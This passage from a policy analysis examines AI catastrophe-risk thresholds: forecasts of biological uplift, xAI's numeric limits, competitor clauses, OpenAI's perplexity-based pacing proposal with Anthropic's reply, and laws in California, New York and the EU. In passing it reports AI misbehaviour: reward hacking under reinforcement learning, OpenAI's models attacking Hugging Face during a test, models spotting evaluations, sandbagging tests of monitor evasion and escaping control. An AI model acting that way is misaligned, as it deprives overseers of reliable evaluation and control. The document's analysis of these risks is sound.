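This does not mean that the annual risk has risen to 1.5%. Experts who thought the result was more than five years away may have been imagining a far more capable AI than o3, one that could also help with the many parts of an attack that the test leaves out. If the test was easier for AI than they thought, passing it is weaker evidence of danger. Their error about timing is therefore also a reason to doubt the 1.5% estimate.

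A later experiment measured practical help more directly. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some of them to use only the internet and the rest to use AI models from mid-2025 as well, including some without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many participants would complete all three tasks:

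| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about nine people succeeded, too few to rule out that AI doubled the success rate. But the AI group's rate was clearly far below 27%. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, although their group was small.

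Forecasters in the first survey expected AI to pass a test later than it did, and those in the second overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory, so anyone using such forecasts would not know whether to adjust them up or down. The trial's models are also more than a year old, which makes its results hard to interpret, as happened with Anthropic's wet-lab trial. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% by 2030.

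Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, so its 0.3% does not independently confirm the earlier 0.3% estimate. Forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

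### Do companies use numbers to decide?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* observed in 2024 that companies had no clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept. The main safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI still do not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that a company still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, perhaps a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon.

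xAI did adopt numerical limits, but on test scores. Its *RMF Draft* (2025), published in February of that year, had a placeholder of "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a virology test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, set two limits for releasing a model, which xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated in December:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
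- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when somebody pressures it to lie.

These limits are precise, but neither corresponds to a known level of risk. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, objected that xAI did not specify whether the first limit applied to users trying to jailbreak the model. It also argued that MASK has little to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would pass, but nobody has shown that it would be much safer than one that lies 51% of the time.

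xAI also interpreted the second limit loosely. It wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, did not "pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted, the limit contained no exception for programming models.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, omits both numbers. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable" numerically. The new policy may lead to better decisions if the estimates are good, because the old limits measured little of the danger. But outsiders could have run MASK and compared the result with the old limit, which they cannot do with a level of acceptable risk that xAI has not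 stated.

A limit for AI would need to cover the total number of deaths as well as the risk to each person, so copying a per-person limit from another industry would not be enough. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A 1.5% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, spread over 8 billion people, is a risk of about 1 in 5 million per person a year. That risk would be broadly acceptable under the nuclear standard, even though it means 1,500 expected deaths a year.

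### Why nobody can backtest a catastrophe

A bank's daily VaR faces about 250 checks a year. An annual estimate of catastrophe faces only one, and the result is nearly always that nothing happened. Suppose a company claims that the risk is below 1% a year. To reject a true risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence, it would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

For the experts' baseline of 0.3%, it would need about 1,000 years.

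Shorter periods provide very little evidence. Suppose somebody considers annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% under the lower figure and 86% under the higher one. After ten such years, the person should be about 53% confident in the lower figure, up from 50%. An epidemic in the first year would be much stronger evidence, raising confidence in the higher figure to 83%, but at least 100,000 people would have died.

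Even 300 years of data would be a poor test of the estimate, because the risk changes over time. The 2025 survey was about 2028, and by 2030 the models, the safeguards and the methods of attack will all have changed.

### What people can check instead

Researchers can test some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Active Site measured whether novices could do laboratory work, and similar trials could measure how often an AI-assisted attacker gains administrator rights in a realistic network. A trial of one step can show that an important input to the estimate is wrong, though it cannot confirm the whole estimate. Trials also cannot cover every step, since no ethical experiment can measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

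The starting point can sometimes be tested too. Murray and colleagues calculated that the ten ransomware groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all the criminals doing similar work earned as much per person, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to a published figure of $813 million for 2024. This suggests the inputs are plausible together, although large errors in two of them could cancel out.

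Forecasts of AI ability give quicker feedback. The prediction about virologists proved wrong within months, and keeping a record of such predictions can show which forecasters do best. ForecastBench compares forecasts by people and AI systems, but it does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. A good record of predicting AI test scores would also be limited evidence of skill at predicting epidemics, since a forecaster may understand AI progress well and know little about what attackers want.

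Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they can expose an estimate that is far too low. Suppose a company believes that the annual chance of catastrophe is 0.01% and that there are 100 serious near misses for every catastrophe. It should expect one serious near miss a century. Two in a year would mean one of its assumptions is almost certainly wrong. However, this check depends on the ratio of 100, which is itself a guess, and on the company noticing its near misses. Anthropic, for example, took eleven months to find a gap in its classifiers.

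### Whether to estimate anyway

Murray and colleagues think numbers are worth publishing because other experts can see exactly where they disagree. A critic of the ransomware estimate can argue that there are 40 criminal groups instead of 10 and calculate that this would quadruple the harm. There is no comparable way to correct a rating of "low". Numbers also allow people to compare safeguards, as the epidemic survey did, and to see which missing evidence would change the result most. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

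The main argument against estimating is that a precise figure can hide how little evidence supports it. The 200 attempts a year in the ransomware example came from three rough calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The two higher ones assumed a success rate of about 10%, but the finished model uses 6.4%. With that rate, the same calculations would have given roughly 550 and 625 attempts. A reader who saw only the headline figure of $102 million would not know this, but Murray and colleagues, to their credit, published their working. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and recommend them only for comparisons and for judging the direction of change.

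Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, can also distort estimates. Murray and colleagues showed their reviewers a finished baseline and worried that this drew the reviewers' own estimates towards it. In the follow-up biological survey, forecasters' estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. They may have learned from the evidence or copied the group, and without outbreaks to compare with the forecasts, nobody can tell how much of the agreement is justified. A published estimate of 0.2% could create false confidence, as UBS's low VaR for mortgage securities did.

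These problems are most serious when a decision depends on the exact number. A rule against releasing any model that adds more than $500 million a year in cyber losses could give opposite answers depending on whether it uses the human or the simulated panel's estimate. The choice between two safeguards is often less sensitive to such errors, because a wrong estimate of the number of attackers affects both options equally. The comparison can still mislead if the estimates leave out the attack that one of the safeguards is best at stopping.

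Asking for estimates before showing anyone else's figures would reduce anchoring. Forecasters can also commit in advance to how new evidence should change their estimates. Before learning the laboratory trial's result, Parry and colleagues' participants recorded how different outcomes would affect their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. In the later survey, they put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If a repeat finds this and they leave their estimates at 0.2%, others can ask why without waiting for an epidemic.

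## Shared limits across companies and the 2026 perplexity proposal

A company that stops at its own threshold loses time and revenue, and the danger remains if a rival passes the same point without stopping. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping the implied promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

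Several developers have handled this problem by writing exceptions into their policies. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began arguing for limits that would apply to every leading developer. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a number to base those limits on.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax its own safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen developers with published frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. Three of them worded it as follows:

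| Company and date of policy | When it may relax its safeguards | What it promises if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | To acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | To announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
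| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Nothing specific |

These clauses have become broader over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. Its October 2024 policy replaced this with roughly the wording in the table, and the current version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI had no such clause until April 2025. When it added one, Max Tegmark, who runs a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, complained that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

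The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, a second company that blocks the same request may spend a lot of money without making anyone much safer. But Williams and colleagues point out that before relaxing its own safeguards, the company has to establish that the rival's model is over the threshold and has weaker safeguards, and that the change would add little risk.

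All of this is hard to establish. In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, although it had complete access to the model. It would know much less about a competitor's model. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and other safeguards can't be seen in a model's behavior. A company judging a rival is also likely to err in its own favor, because it saves money by concluding that the rival is careless.

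Even if the company judges its rival correctly, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. For loss of control, each model is a separate source of danger. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

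Small exceptions can also compound. Suppose each company accepts a change that raises the total risk by 5%, which it considers too small to matter. After ten such decisions, the total risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can relax its safeguards in one step, but the least careful company still sets the minimum. Williams and colleagues doubted that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

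Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Sam Altman has since argued that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's competitor clause makes its safety depend partly on its rivals, and since August the company has been rewriting the framework that contains the clause.

### Whether the companies' thresholds match

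A company can compare a rival's model with its own only if both companies have a similar idea of what counts as dangerous. The three largest US developers do not agree on this for cyberattacks. The table applies each developer's threshold to a model with the same abilities as Astra. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic entries are based on the comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks | Would a model like Astra cross it? |
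|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help | Yes, in OpenAI's judgment |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm | Unclear without estimates of how many attackers would use it and what damage they would do |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | None | There is nothing to cross |

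OpenAI's threshold describes the model, while Google DeepMind's also depends on the rest of the world. A model could therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold one year and fall below it the next if software makers fixed enough flaws in between. The estimates by Murray and colleagues show how much uncertainty there would be about whether a model had crossed it.

This mismatch can trigger a competitor clause even if every company keeps its promises. Suppose Google DeepMind built a model with Astra's abilities, estimated that it would add little harm, and released it with ordinary safeguards. The release would comply with Google DeepMind's own policy. But OpenAI would see a rival with a Critical model and weaker protections, and its framework allows it to relax its own requirements in that situation.

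Some thresholds also move as other companies' models improve. Amazon's 2025 thresholds counted only the help a model gives beyond other public research and tools. Microsoft's assessment considered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's framework treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same week could each argue that an attacker would have succeeded with the other's model.

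### Calls to slow down together

By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were openly discussing a coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* then proposed that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and planned to give evaluators from several outside organizations the same access as its internal risk staff.

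OpenAI took a similar position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and would work on voluntary ones without waiting for governments. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman told employees in October about three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it very difficult to get every leading developer to agree.

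A general promise to slow down is almost impossible to check. Developers need a measure that all of them can calculate, much as banks needed one before JPMorgan released RiskMetrics. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity as that measure.

### What log-perplexity measures

AI developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model sees part of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate", then does the same for every other token in the test text. For a text of N tokens, log-perplexity is

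L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Researchers also call this the pretraining loss. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power L.

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is

−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

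and its perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores for the first time in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measures them on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The middle column of the table converts each score into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

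| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce major results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects but has not seen |

Small improvements in prediction have thus accompanied very large changes in what models can do. But nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which score, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, and Pachocki acknowledged that he did not know what models could do in that range or whether current tests would detect it.

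### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a measure of prediction should track general intelligence no matter how much of development AI has taken over. He also expected that models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range would more often recognize when someone was testing them, and that current checks on their behavior would work less well.

He therefore proposed that developers agree on a series of limits, defined by perplexity "and other measurements", and stay within each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers look for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Companies would also agree on how to evaluate the new models and test each other's safety cases. Stanciuc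 noted that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

Perplexity has advantages as a common measure. A capability test stops being useful once models get everything right, as Astra did on ExploitBench, but log-perplexity can keep falling. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Publishing the scores had a downside for OpenAI too, because competitors can now see how far the company has got.

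There may also be little time to negotiate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent one.

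The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the acceleration may be partly an artifact. One reason to suspect this is that OpenAI measures its models on code, and newer models train more heavily on code. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test set was small. Mowshowitz doubted that these problems explained the change. Even a fivefold acceleration would be almost as urgent as a sevenfold one.

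### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He considered loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with basing a limit on it.

The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

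| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical losses, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. A limit of 0.90 would have wrongly stopped GPT-4.5 and wrongly allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

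Mowshowitz noticed the same problem in OpenAI's data. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar losses, so a limit based on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so loss now reflects more of the progress than it did.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its score without changing what its model can do, for example by altering the training setup or the format of the test. A lower loss indicates a better model, so a company that wanted to appear within a limit would try to make its loss look higher, which is easy to do. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.69 and the limit is 0.70. If the company trains it to give one token in every 1,000 a probability about 500 million times too low, the average loss rises by 0.02, to 0.71. The model would be practically as useful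 as before.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an even simpler example. A model that can never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Tricks this crude should be obvious to anyone who sees the score for each token, but they should be much harder to spot in a published average.

Perplexity can mislead without any cheating too, because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model wins on perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Take a test in which every token has two possible values:

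- Model A gives the correct value a probability of 60% on nine-tenths of the tokens and 40% on the rest. It is right 90% of the time, and its loss is 0.55.
- Model B gives the correct value a probability of 99% on 95% of the tokens and one in a million on the rest. It is right 95% of the time, but its loss is 0.70.

Kaplan's last objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get a high score in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI concluded that its models attacked Hugging Face in July while trying to solve a test. A limit that encouraged more reinforcement learning could reduce models' general ability and still make them harder to control.

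Kaplan instead wanted developers to combine measures of how capable a model is overall, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supported placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and said that Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others.

These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to assess reliably. For example, neither Anthropic nor METR could rule out that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research. A model that is good at evading monitoring might also deliberately underperform on tests of that skill. Pachocki had already written "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan agree on more than the exchange suggests. A combination would probably work best if any one measure could trigger the limit, because a company that kept its loss high through tricks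 or heavier reinforcement learning would still reach the limit on capability.

### Making the scores comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot compare their published losses directly because each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Kaplan therefore compared only the trends.

The companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Using more tokens per word lowers the loss per token, because each token contains less information and is easier to guess.

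Suppose two companies' models predict the same 6,000-character passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 1,170 in both cases:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,300 | 1,950 |
| Total loss | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Loss per character | 0.195 | 0.195 |

On loss per token, Company B would appear to be far beyond anything OpenAI has reported, and a common limit of 0.70 would stop it immediately. Dividing the total loss by something that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters, solves this, as the last row shows. Several OpenAI researchers replied to Davidmanheim's objection that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. Read naively, though, the measure would have held back OpenAI's main rival first, and Davidmanheim still thought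 it unfortunate that other people had to explain why it would need correcting to be fair.

Choosing the test text is harder, because every company would have to use the same one, and a model that had trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. Using private code, as OpenAI did, avoids this but prevents anyone outside the company from repeating its measurements. A neutral evaluator could keep a secret collection of recent writing and code, replace it regularly, and run every company's model on it. The choice of text may matter less than it seems, since Ivanov found that models' perplexity scores on web pages, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, were strongly correlated.

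The evaluator would need access to the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Companies rarely release the base models of their best systems. The present arrangement is much weaker because each company would score itself on its own code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) observed. A company close to a limit on loss would have the same reason to accept an error in its favor as JPMorgan's traders had in 2012.

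### How much a limit on perplexity would slow progress

Kaplan's pairs of models show that capability can rise while loss stays the same, but they don't show how fast it rises. Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, estimated the rate from 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. All were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. For each, Ivanov measured the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for the tokenizer, and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

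A linear equation using only log-perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It gave these results:

| | Points a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at fixed perplexity | 6.9 | 4.8 to 9.0 (95% interval) |
| Progress of the best open-weight models | 13.3 | 11.6 to 14.9 (90% interval) |
| First row as a share of the second | 52% | 35% to 75% (95% interval) |

About half of the progress would therefore have continued even if pretraining had stopped improving. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at best make a year's progress take just under two years, with a range from about one year and four months to almost three years.

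The estimate may not apply to the leading companies. Ivanov's sample has only nineteen models and omits DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the larger open-weight models, because it did not fit on the available machine. The best closed models may also benefit more from reinforcement learning than open ones do. The data come from a period without a limit, when developers could improve pretraining whenever that was cheaper. Under a limit, they would move money and researchers to the methods still allowed, so progress at fixed perplexity would probably be faster than 52% of the old rate.

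Halving the speed of progress could still be worthwhile, as Ivanov points out. If researchers need two years to develop better AI monitoring, models would advance about 27 points in that time at the full rate and about 14 at half that rate. But models would continue to become more capable after reaching a limit on perplexity, so it would not be the "stopping point" that Pachocki called for in an interview published on December 7.

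### What an agreement would still need

A limit also needs a rule for when developers may pass it, and the proposal's rule is less developed than its number. The milestone, "a successor" to chain-of-thought monitoring, could mean a method that catches nearly all misbehavior or one that works only slightly better than the old one. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level was similarly vague. If the companies agreed on 0.70 but each decided for itself whether it had reached the milestone, the limit would bind only the most cautious of them.

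Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubted that anyone would soon have strong evidence that it was safe to continue. He also objected to limiting individual models, because companies would go on discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and could make a sudden leap once it ended or somebody stole those methods. He preferred limits on computing power, or a compulsory delay before companies use new models. A limit on computing power would also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need computers to test their ideas, but it doesn't account for gains in efficiency, which perplexity captures.

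Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also supported limits in an essay on November 30. They pointed to the company's September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief noted that neither their essay nor Pachocki's named an outside body to check compliance, whereas Kaplan's reply included outside evaluators. The competitive disadvantage of pausing is a good reason to want such a body, because a company that stops at a limit needs to know that its rivals have stopped too, and their own reports are unlikely to convince it.

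Companies that negotiate a limit also take a legal risk. Under antitrust law, agreements between competitors to hold back a product are generally suspect, even when made for a good reason. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

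The lawsuit may fail, since several executives can express the same opinion without having agreed on anything. A common limit on perplexity would be much closer to an actual agreement. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that each company adopt the limits individually, which may make them look less like an agreement. Publishing loss curves also looks less like collusion than exchanging them privately. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the problem for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

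By December 7 the companies had not agreed on any limit. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a curve that the other could not check, and they still disagreed about what a limit should measure.

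## Laws that hold companies to thresholds they wrote themselves

The leading AI companies have not agreed on a common limit. Since January 2026, California has required the largest of them to follow the limits they publish for themselves, and New York will do the same from January 2027. In the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice must sort risks into tiers and explain which risks they accept. In all three places, the company still decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous.

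### What the laws require

California's SB 53 replaced a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. The developer must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. It may not make misleading statements about these risks or its compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

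New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's definitions and duties but gives developers less time to report incidents.

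The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code's requirements for thresholds go further than those in the state laws. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable, and that decision must include a safety margin.

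| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Any provider of such a model |
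| Harm that counts | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with no set number |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
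| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The figures for the New York fines come from a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In both states, a risk is catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

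In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat any developer that signed the EU Code as meeting the state's requirements. The final law has no such provision. It lets the state accept equivalent federal rules instead of its own, but only for reporting incidents.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published a separate document for these laws in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy, with more detailed commitments. The two documents overlap but differ in several important ways:

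| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
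| Top cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, with nearly the same wording as Critical |
| If the risk is too high | At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Do not deploy the model without further safeguards |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own | No provision |

OpenAI adopted California's figures almost exactly and uses them for Europe too, although EU law sets no number. Unlike OpenAI's numerical example, California's definition counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An accident that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's example, though OpenAI's broader phrase "severe harm" could still cover it.

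The legal document's damage figure is at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's, yet the cyber thresholds barely changed. If OpenAI derived its capability thresholds from the amount of harm it was willing to accept, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, a much lower limit on harm should normally produce a lower threshold. A model could probably help someone cause $1 billion in damage well before it could break into many well-defended systems on its own. Tier 2, which resembles OpenAI's High level, may already cover such a model, but outsiders can't check this because the document does not match either tier to the legal definition.

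The missing promise to halt matters more, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the newer document, which lacks the promise, as that framework. When Astra approached the Critical level in August, California therefore probably could not enforce the promise directly under SB 53. The state might still have a case if OpenAI broke the promise, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI wrote that the two documents together describe its practices.

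### What legal force does to a wrong threshold

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own threshold, but not for choosing a bad one. If the threshold is too high, the company can release a dangerous model and still comply. If it is too low, the company has to pay for unnecessary safeguards until it changes the framework. It can do that at any time, but must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to correct thresholds that are too strict than ones that are too lax. Over several revisions, this could turn random errors into a consistent bias towards lax thresholds.

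The 30-day period for explaining a change starts when the change is made, so a company near a threshold can rewrite the threshold first and explain later. JPMorgan did much the same with its value-at-risk (VaR) model in January 2012. EU banks now need a supervisor's permission for such a change, but none of the three AI laws requires permission to change a threshold.

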